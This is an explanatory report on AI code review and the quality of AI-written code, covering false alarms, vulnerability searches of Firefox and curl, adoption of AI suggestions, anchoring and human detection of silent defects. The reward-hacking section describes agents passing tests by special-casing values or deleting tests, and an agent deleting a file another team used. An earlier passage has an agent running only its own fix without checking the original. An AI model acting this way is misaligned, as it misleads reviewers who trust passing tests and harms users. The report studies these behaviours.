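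The explanations make a rejection easier to check. For example, Claude Haiku rejected a function that should find the largest number dividing two others. It worked through the numbers 35 and 21 and showed that the function would call itself with the same two numbers again and so never finish, which a programmer can verify in a minute. When the models correctly rejected a program, their explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of cases, as judged by other AI models. Their fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the problems with the most thorough tests.

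Fixes for code that isn't broken are riskier. Among programs that still counted as correct after the relabelling, 28.9% of the proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run, so a programmer who accepts every suggestion could add bugs.

Stronger models had fewer false alarms. With the labels from the first audit, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs when asked for an explanation and fix, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku model. Running code did not prevent false alarms. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, on 300 programs. It caught every buggy program but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, the agent replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, so it never checked whether the original failed.

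### Searching old code for vulnerabilities

AI searches of long-lived software can find defects that people missed, and the maintainers can then judge which ones are real. Unlike ordinary review, these searches examine code that is already in use. The best-documented searches are of the Firefox browser and curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. People wrote most of the code in both projects before coding agents existed.

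Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found that older models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be practical. In February 2026 it fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Claude had found, and rated 14 of them high severity, according to SC Media. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security bugs identified by Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The bugs found in this effort included one that was 15 years old and one that was 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

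The model accounted for only part of the improvement. Mozilla's system tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. The system then runs the test and discards reports that it can't reproduce. Unlike the Codex agent in Farrag's experiment, the model has to make the original code fail. Engineers still have to remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and review the repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

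The count of 271 includes only bugs that Mozilla accepted and fixed. Mozilla doesn't say how many reports its engineers rejected, so the precision of the search is unknown. A high rating doesn't mean that someone could take over a computer with that bug alone. Mozilla generally assigns the rating based on how the program crashes, without building a working attack, and an attacker would usually have to combine several bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against using the number of published vulnerabilities as a measure of security. Companies don't have to publish vulnerabilities they find themselves, and Mozilla recently began to list separately many bugs that it used to group together.

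The curl project also publishes its rejections. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had earlier ended its rewards for bug reports because of worthless AI-generated submissions, as Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues recount in *Vibe Coding* (2026). By May, however, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credited various AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. The project also uses AI reviewers alongside human ones on new pull requests, and Stenberg thinks its code would be worse without the AI reviews.

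The Mythos scan itself was less impressive. The model examined 176,000 lines of curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which only one was real, according to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

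| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for problems of any kind. Its reports gave maintainers 41 things to fix, but 40 of the reports were mislabelled as vulnerabilities, which matters when deciding what is urgent. The vulnerability figure is low partly because the project had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Many of the bugs also involved unlikely combinations of options that no user had complained about. Following the advice in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability it described.

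In September, an Anthropic researcher used the scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of the project's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and the project moved up its next release to fix it.

Later discoveries can show that an earlier search missed vulnerabilities, although these counts can't give its detection rate. The October release of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and by November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, according to Stenberg. Programmers may have added a few of these after the Mythos scan in May, but most were probably already there when the scan found just one.

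Worthless reports had almost disappeared by then, but curl's maintainers were now getting too many valid ones. They took all of July off from vulnerability reports to recover. In October they began asking people to submit less serious reports publicly, partly in the hope that others would help assess them. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 reports in November, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

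## Do programmers act on what the machine reports?

Programmers act on an AI reviewer's comments less often than on a colleague's. In one large comparison, open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so the projects adopted about the same number from each group. These percentages cover all suggestions, while uptake in the strict sense counts only correct reports, and many of the suggestions that programmers turned down were wrong.

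### How false alarms drown out correct warnings

A correct comment can't prevent a bug if the programmer merges the change without reading it. But programmers may have a sensible reason for skipping comments, because they can't tell a correct one from a false alarm without looking into it. If that takes two minutes per comment and three in four comments are correct, finding each real problem takes less than three minutes on average. If only one in ten is correct, it takes 20 minutes, and a programmer with a deadline may skip all the comments.

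In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one of whom said of automated checks that "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them". A tool's bad reputation may also persist after the tool improves. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee expected people to ignore the company's review bot because its first versions had been so noisy.

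In the survey, 45% said that authors left AI comments unanswered at least half the time. Some of those comments needed no response, since only 23% said that comments which did need one went unanswered that often. When asked about their own behaviour as reviewers, 89% said they checked whether AI comments were valid, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. Reviewers may well be more careful than authors, but people also tend to describe their own habits more favourably than other people's.

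Developers can stop using an AI reviewer if it produces little of value. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers to use an AI reviewer in their daily work for 15 days. Two used it regularly, five sometimes and two only once. They complained that it merely explained the code, focused on irrelevant areas or got facts wrong. The tool ran on open models such as Llama 2, which are far weaker than today's models.

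### Equal totals from unequal rates

The 16.6% and 56.5% figures come from Zhong and colleagues, who found that 113,684 of their review conversations contained an explicit code suggestion, in which the reviewer writes replacement lines that the author can apply directly. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, the new line was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the edit remained in the merged code.

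| | AI reviewers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 155,397 | 123,393 |
| Code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share of suggestions adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Suggestions adopted (calculated) | About 14,610 | About 14,505 |

The percentages apply to the second row, not the first, so the totals are almost equal. But the table counts only ready-made code suggestions. If a colleague writes "shouldn't this be 50 or more?" and the programmer fixes the condition, that fix isn't counted. AI reviewers included a code suggestion in 57% of the conversations they started, while human reviewers did so in only 21%.

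Zhong and colleagues also tracked whether conversations led to any related change, including those where the reviewer used only words. When people discussed human-written code with each other, 47.6% of conversations led to a change. When an AI reviewer started the conversation about such code, 24.5% led to a change without anyone replying, and a few more did after a reply. By this broader measure, people are about twice as likely as AI reviewers to get a change, rather than more than three times as likely. People also had more conversations that led to changes, roughly 56,000 compared with about 38,000 AI-started ones that did so without a reply.

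Human reviewers made 616 ready-made suggestions that a language model classed as being about defects, and authors adopted 53.7% of them, or about 330. AI reviewers made 33,019, and authors adopted 16.7%, or about 5,500. Authors therefore adopted about 17 times as many suggestions from AI reviewers, which a team that looked only at the adoption rate would miss. This doesn't mean that AI reviewers fixed 17 times as many bugs, because people may describe most bugs in words, and nobody confirmed that the adopted suggestions fixed real ones.

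The adoption rates combine suggestions on human-written and AI-written code, so they do not show exactly how often programmers adopt an AI reviewer's suggestions on human-written code. Human accounts submitted the code discussed in 99% of the conversations that AI reviewers started and 95% of those that people started, but some of that code may also be AI-written.

People exchanged 11.8% more comments when reviewing an agent's code than when reviewing another person's. Only 17.5% of the conversations about agents' code led to a related change after the person's first round of comments, and two thirds continued with a reply from the agent. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The extra comments may therefore reflect agents replying to everything as much as code that needs more discussion.

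### Why programmers turn suggestions down

To find out why authors didn't adopt AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had drawn a reply:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Someone fixed the problem differently | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| Someone said it was fixed, but no matching edit exists | 11.2% |
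| The developer preferred another way of writing it | 10.2% |
| Other reasons, mainly putting it off until later | 9.5% |

The second row matters most for uptake because the AI reviewer raised a problem and someone fixed it, yet the suggestion counts as not adopted. Programmers were right to turn down the suggestions in the first row, and probably most of those in the third. The true uptake of correct reports is therefore higher than 16.6%, but this sample can't show by how much. Around 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the first comment, and programmers may have different reasons for ignoring a comment without replying.

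Leaving comments unanswered was just as common in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. Nobody had marked 15,652 of the comments as resolved, and only 1,056 of those had any reply. In a sample of 470, the most common reason for refusing, given in 112 cases, was that the code was written that way on purpose. In one case, an agent objected that an alert stayed on the screen too long, and the developer replied that this was intended. Another 67 comments were incorrect.

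A project's most active developers defended a deliberate choice in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for less active ones. They probably know more of the reasons behind the code, which an AI reviewer often can't see. In Zhong and colleagues' data, human suggestions were adopted most often (75.8%) when they passed on knowledge, such as a project's conventions or the new name of a class. AI reviewers hardly ever made suggestions of this kind.

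The AI suggestions that programmers do accept add slightly more code than the human ones. Zhong and colleagues measured source files before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. On average, 100 suggestions from AI reviewers added 24 lines of code, compared with nine for people. The AI suggestions also added about four possible paths through the code per 100, while the human ones removed about six. More paths generally make code harder to follow and test. The differences are small, and 102 of the 111 measurements didn't differ significantly. They may also reflect what the reviewers were asking for. For example, a check for missing orders might be worth having in the shop's shipping function, even though it would add both lines and a path.

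### Why other studies report 1% or 73%

Estimates of how often programmers act on AI comments vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,486 comments by four AI reviewers with 1,166 by people in the same 51 projects over the same periods. The projects ran the AI reviewers through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks. One language model judged whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and another judged whether later edits had addressed it. On a sample that people had also labelled, the models correctly judged whether a comment was both specific and addressed about 91.5% of the time.

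Programmers addressed 60% of the human comments, but between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. Vagueness explains some of this gap, but not most of it. About 40% of the comments by the most widely used tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview, contained no suggestion or only a general one. But among comments specific enough to judge, programmers still addressed about 79% of the human ones and 9% of the AI ones.

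Cynthia and colleagues report far higher figures of 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. They counted a comment as resolved when someone marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub, which a person can do without changing any code. The count also leaves out comments that developers accepted but never marked as resolved, which happened in 114 of the 470 discussions they sampled.

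| What counts as acting | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Someone marks the discussion as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | 54.8–72.9% | Not measured |
| A related change follows (Zhong and colleagues) | 24.5%, plus some after replies | 47.6% |
| The author adopts the suggested code (Zhong and colleagues) | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Later edits address the comment (Sun and colleagues) | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |

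The tools differ too. Sun and colleagues selected theirs in January 2025, and all the comments they analysed came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models. Programmers addressed 5.4% of the specific comments from GPT-3.5 models and 12.6% of those from GPT-4 models, so better models probably help. How a tool presents its comments seems to matter at least as much. The two tools that attached comments to particular lines did better than the two that reviewed a whole file at once. The best of the four, by CodeRabbit, gave its model more than 400 words of instructions that told it to avoid generalities.

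Authors were also more likely to act when they had asked for the review. With ChatGPT-CodeReview, they addressed 12.8% of specific comments when someone had triggered the tool by hand and 6.8% when it ran automatically. The difference may be due more to the people than to the tool, because someone who requests a review presumably wants to use it.

More experienced programmers acted on a smaller share of the specific AI comments they received. Those with up to 124 earlier contributions addressed 16%, while those with more than about 1,000 addressed only 3.3%. The most experienced group acted on 61% of the comments from people, though there were only 28 of these, so they don't seem to resist criticism in general. They may learn less from the AI's comments, or they may have stopped reading them after seeing too many bad ones.

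Both studies found that including code helps. Cynthia and colleagues counted 75.5% of comments with a ready-made fix as useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. In Sun and colleagues' data, programmers addressed 23% of specific AI comments that consisted mostly of code and 4% of those that contained none. But a higher adoption rate is only an improvement if the comments are right, and a ready-made fix is easy to apply without thinking. Farrag found that more than a quarter of the fixes that models proposed for correct programs didn't work. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people had introduced problems by changing code in response to AI comments that looked plausible but made no sense.

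Programmers sometimes act on a suggestion after discussing it with the AI reviewer. Sun and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that proposed a stricter test for a function that thins out a series of measurements. When a senior developer objected that rounding would make the test fail, the AI reviewer suggested a version with some tolerance, which the developer used. This seems to be unusual. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 19.1% of AI-started conversations that reached a human reply ended in a change at that point, and only 7.2% of those that reached a second human reply did.

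### Looking where the machine points

An AI review can also affect what people find for themselves. Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4, so their experiment is now mostly history as a test of what AI reviewers can find, but it remains useful evidence of how people respond to one. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average. The programs were between 75 and 528 lines long, and each review took place under one of three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

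- The developer worked alone.
- The developer started from GPT-4's review and could keep, edit or delete its comments.
- The developer started from a complete list of the planted issues. The researchers had written it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that it was automatic.

| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the starting review | None supplied | 42% on average | 100% |
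| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the points GPT-4 had raised, but they added too little of their own. GPT-4's points covered 42% of the planted issues, and the reviewers still finished with about the same share as people who had started from nothing.

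If GPT-4 and the developers had found issues independently, together they should have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). One explanation for the shortfall is anchoring, in which people stay close to the starting point they are given. Another is overlap. If GPT-4 found only issues the developers would have noticed anyway, the developers would still find 50% even if they searched just as hard.

The comments support the anchoring explanation. Reviewers who worked alone commented on a wide variety of lines, while those who started from a supplied review tended to stay near the lines it named. Excluding the points they kept from GPT-4, the second group also found fewer issues, about 4.7 per review compared with 7.7 for people working alone. The researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to give reliable results.

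Directing reviewers to particular parts of the code can help as well as harm. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which seeing existing comments helped reviewers notice certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Anchoring does the most harm when the defects the AI reviewer missed are unlike the ones it reported.

Even when reviewers had a complete and correct list of the planted issues, there was no sign that it saved them time. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI slowed them down either. Reviewers still had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. They also couldn't know that the list included every planted issue, so they had reason to keep looking.

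Newer models would surely find more than 42% of the planted issues, and on programs this small they might find nearly all of them. Anchoring would then do little damage, because most of the defects would be in the places the AI reviewer flagged. On large pull requests, where recent tools still missed most of the issues people had noticed, anchoring could still lead reviewers to overlook many defects. People will also still have to check the comments from better models unless they trust the models enough to stop, and then nobody would catch the remaining errors.

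In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% of developers said that AI had made their reviewing faster, 11% said it had made it slower, and 78% thought it had improved the quality. These are impressions, not measurements. Developers who used AI for review didn't find it any easier to keep up with the number of pull requests, and 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

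### Should the AI's review come first?

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished, but developers may not like that order. At WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten developers each review two of the company's real pull requests with an AI assistant that could search the code and the written requirements. For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked it something. The researchers varied which pull request went with which mode.

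Most of the developers preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code, because it immediately gave them an overview they would otherwise have had to put together themselves. Some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code or wanted to keep control of the review. One worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's list and missing something else. The experiment recorded the developers' preferences, not how many defects they found, so they could still miss more defects with the more popular mode.

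The same developer suggested having the assistant summarize the code, then looking for problems by hand, and only then asking the assistant whether there were any more. That order might keep most of the benefit of both approaches, because people valued the AI-first mode largely for its summary, while the worry about anchoring concerns the list of problems. A tool could easily show the summary before the review and the list after it. But a summary can mislead too, if it describes what the change is supposed to do rather than what it does. Neither experiment tested this order.

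## Does AI-written code contain more defects, or different ones?

It is unclear whether today's coding agents write more defects per change than people do. At one company, AI was writing about 90% of changes by April 2026, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones hadn't risen. But merged changes from early 2025 agents needed a fix about 1.6 times as often as people's. Agents and people make many of the same kinds of mistakes, but some agents also write code that passes the tests without doing the task.

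A reviewer who catches a fixed share of defects misses more of them when the code contains more, so a comparison of the two kinds of review depends on how many defects AI-written and human-written code each contain.

### What happens after the merge

The most recent measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the developers mostly used Claude Code, and the last months came after the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, while the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than a new feature, although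 the researchers couldn't check whether the fix touched the same files.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it probably can't support a stronger conclusion. Counting reverts misses any defect that nobody notices or that someone repairs without undoing the whole change. They estimate that each developer opened about 1.8 times as many pull requests with AI and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the total number of reverts still rose. The company also introduced AI reviewers during those months, so the code may have had more defects than before when it was submitted, which were then caught in review.

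Studies of public projects draw on many more teams, but even those published in 2026 mostly cover older agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared 2,012 agent changes with 4,063 human changes, all merged into popular GitHub projects by June 2025. It looked for a bug fix to the same file within 30 days, and human annotators and a language model judged whether the fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) drew on the same public dataset but counted reverts within 90 days and text patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counted potential breaking changes, which may stop other code from working.

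| What the researchers counted | AI-written | Human-written | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that needed a fix | 3.68% | 2.34% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Merged changes followed by a revert | 6.1–14.5%, depending on the agent | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Changes with a possible security weakness | 2.9% | 4.6% | Kraishan |
| Patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% | *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* |

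People did better than agents only in the first row, where agents' code had about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged changes. The size of that gap is quite uncertain. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were somewhere between 1.1 and 2.4 times as high for agents as for people.

The rows can give conflicting results even for a single agent. OpenAI's Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data, at 6.1%, but the highest rate of fixes among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, at 5.5%. Perhaps teams repaired its changes instead of undoing them. Kraishan's method may also have miscounted reverts, because it looked for revert-style messages on later edits to a change's most-edited file, and some of those edits may have undone something else.

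Measured defect rates also depend on whose fixes are counted. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked who had edited the file just before. The previous edit came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all edits would predict. This measure counts only fixes by people, so it could make Claude Code's code look safer than it is. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged changes, all of which the measure would miss.

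All these figures leave out defects that reviewers caught before merging. Suppose human-written and AI-written changes each contain one defect on average, but reviewers catch 50% of the defects in people's changes and 30% of those in agents' changes. The agents' merged changes would then contain 1.4 times as many defects, even though agents made no more mistakes than people. This could well have happened in 2025, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

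### Counting before anyone has reviewed the code

Inspecting code straight from the model avoids that problem. For *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions that people had written for public projects. They had language models write their own versions from each function's description, then ran linters and a security scanner on both sets.

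| Author | Python functions with a defect | Java functions with a defect | Python functions with a vulnerability | Java functions with a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 35.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

In the defect columns, neither people nor any one model consistently has the fewest defects, and many of the defects counted are harmless. Nearly half of the warnings about people's Python code came from one rule against using the internal parts of a class, which programmers often break on purpose. The models' most common fault was writing a function that accepts a value and never uses it. Their code was also simpler and more repetitive, and their Python functions averaged four to seven lines, compared with 13 for people.

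Every model did worse than people on vulnerabilities in both languages, though Qwen2.5-Coder was only slightly worse in Python. The gap was widest for some of the most dangerous kinds. ChatGPT's Python code drew 13,419 warnings that an outsider might be able to run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 for people's code. SQL injection, the fault in the online shop's shipping function, was about equally common in Python code by people and by the models.

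These models are now old. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5 from April 2023, and the other two are open models with 33 and 32 billion parameters, both at least two years old. They received only a description and usually the function's first line, with no project to read and no way to run code. The scanners can't check whether a function does what its author wanted, so they wouldn't count a mistake like "more than 50" as a defect in human or AI code.

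Passwords and keys written into the code are one example of how much the results seem to have changed. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's functions drew 5,199 warnings about them, compared with 784 for people's functions. In the 2025 pull requests that Kraishan studied, they appeared in 0.9% of agents' changes and 2.2% of people's. The models had improved by then, and an agent can see how a project stores its passwords. Someone may also have removed the passwords before opening the pull request.

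A controlled experiment is more reassuring about maintainability. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the other participants one of the resulting versions to extend without AI. These developers took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as code written without AI, and the quality of their own code didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

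Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence than a comparison of existing pull requests. But it measured how easy the code was to change, not how many bugs it contained. It also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so a programmer steered the assistant throughout. Code that an agent writes from a two-sentence request may be harder to work with.

### Where the figure of 1.7 comes from

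CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) is the source of a claim, repeated in the technology press, that AI-written pull requests contain 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. It compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI involvement with 150 that didn't. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request and the other group 6.45. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common, and readability problems were more than three times as common. Typos were more common in the human-written pull requests, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*.

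CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer, and the post ends by recommending it. The company sorted the issues using its own categories, and its own tool may have counted them. If so, both totals include false alarms, and the ratio is accurate only if the tool is equally strict with both kinds of code. If it flagged the way models name things, for example, it would inflate the AI total without finding any more bugs.

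The report also counts issues per pull request, not per line, so larger changes will tend to have more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, 1.6 times the median of 41 for other changes. If the pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample differed in size by a similar amount, size alone could explain most of the gap. A reviewer would still have more defects to find in each AI-written change, but hardly more per line.

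### Mistakes in meaning, mistakes in code

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies published up to June 2026. The studies most often reported code that does the wrong thing or crashes, and attributed many of these bugs to hallucination, in which a model makes something up. The survey tallies what researchers reported, and many of them tested models that couldn't run their own code.

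Four kinds of mistake would look quite different at the online shop:

| Mistake | Example | Does running the code expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | The agent applies the 50-euro rule before a discount, but the shop meant after | Only if a test covers a discounted order and expects the right answer |
| Duplicated logic | The agent writes a second copy of the rule for the mobile checkout | No, and the copies may later drift apart |
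| Invented interface | The code calls a function that doesn't exist | Usually, once that line runs |
| Weak test | The test checks only that the shipping cost is a number | No, because the test passes |

Invented interfaces are the most distinctive of these defects, but they are probably becoming less important because an agent that runs its code will usually hit the error and correct it before anyone sees the pull request. Running the code does little to catch misread intent, because the agent is testing the code against its own misunderstanding.

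Errors from misread intent also seem to be the hardest to repair. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 34 programmers and researchers who found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which are also the most like human developers' mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports consistent data from CodeRabbit, in which business-logic errors were more than twice as common in the AI group.

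### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose the shop has a failing test that expects a 60-euro order to ship free, and a programmer asks an agent to make it pass. The agent could correct the shipping rule, add a line that returns 0 when the total is exactly 60, or delete the test. The remaining tests pass in each case, but after either of the last two changes, a customer who spends 70 euros may still pay for shipping. Researchers call those two changes reward hacking, because the agent gets a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

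How often agents cheat varies widely by model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

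A team that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash shouldn't expect most of its pull requests to contain a cheat, because these are Gray Swan's own scenarios and they include other kinds of misconduct. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. But the range still makes it hard to give a single defect rate for AI-written code. It also makes passing tests weaker evidence for an approver, especially if the agent could edit the tests.

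### Why a fair count is hard to get

People choose which tasks to give to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) sorted 9,428 agent pull requests by subject and found that documentation, dependency updates and testing were the most common. Documentation fixes can't break the program, so this mix makes agents look safer than they would on the work that people keep for themselves. Comparing changes within the same project, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because agents and people can still be doing different tasks.

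The size of changes can also distort comparisons between agents. Kraishan found possible security weaknesses in 9.5% of Claude Code's changes, about twice the human rate. But Claude Code's median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for humans.

The number of rejected pull requests is not a reliable count of defects, because teams reject changes for many reasons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the main reasons included reviewers losing interest, someone else having already done the work, and failing tests. Another study, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections.

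Developers also edit what an agent produces before they submit it. One wrote of a pull request that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and eventually closed it unfinished. When such a change is merged, its defect rate reflects both the agent's work and the developer's corrections.

Finally, researchers often have to infer who wrote the code. CodeRabbit treated a pull request as human-written if it found no sign of AI, and says it can't guarantee that these labels were right. Mislabelling usually makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose AI-written changes average 1.5 defects and human-written ones average 1.0, but a third of the "human" group is unlabelled AI code. The "human" group would then average 1.17 defects, and the measured ratio would be about 1.3 instead of 1.5. As more programmers use AI without saying so, it will become harder to find a purely human group for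 comparison.

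## How well do people find defects in AI-written code?

People miss many defects in AI-written code when the automated checks pass. In an experiment from October 2026, participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects in a coding agent's work, and they usually felt confident about the code they got wrong. Believing that an AI wrote the code makes some people look at it longer, but there is little evidence that they find more defects. Researchers don't seem to have run the same test with human-written code, so it is unclear whether people miss more defects in an agent's code than in a colleague's.

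### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to deliver six small Python functions. Their average age was 25, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, where participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or ask the agent about it. The code then had to pass automated checks whose contents participants couldn't see. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

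The researchers controlled what the agent delivered. Each participant got two correct functions, two with a fault that made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
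| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Show the status of machines | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges a class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

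The defect in the last row, like the online shop's "more than 50", makes the code wrong only at the exact boundary. Only one participant in 12 fixed it. The average of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

Most participants did try to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or questioning the agent. The 43 failures break down as follows:

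| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks that were unlikely to expose the defect. To find the refund mistake by testing, a participant had to try a case with a refund, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't help. At the shop, someone could try orders of 30, 49 and 80 euros, see the right shipping cost each time, and still miss the error in the rule.

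Some participants also relied on the agent for checking, asking it to handle edge cases or write tests. This can work only if the person understands what the tests cover. Another participant relied on the checks alone: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

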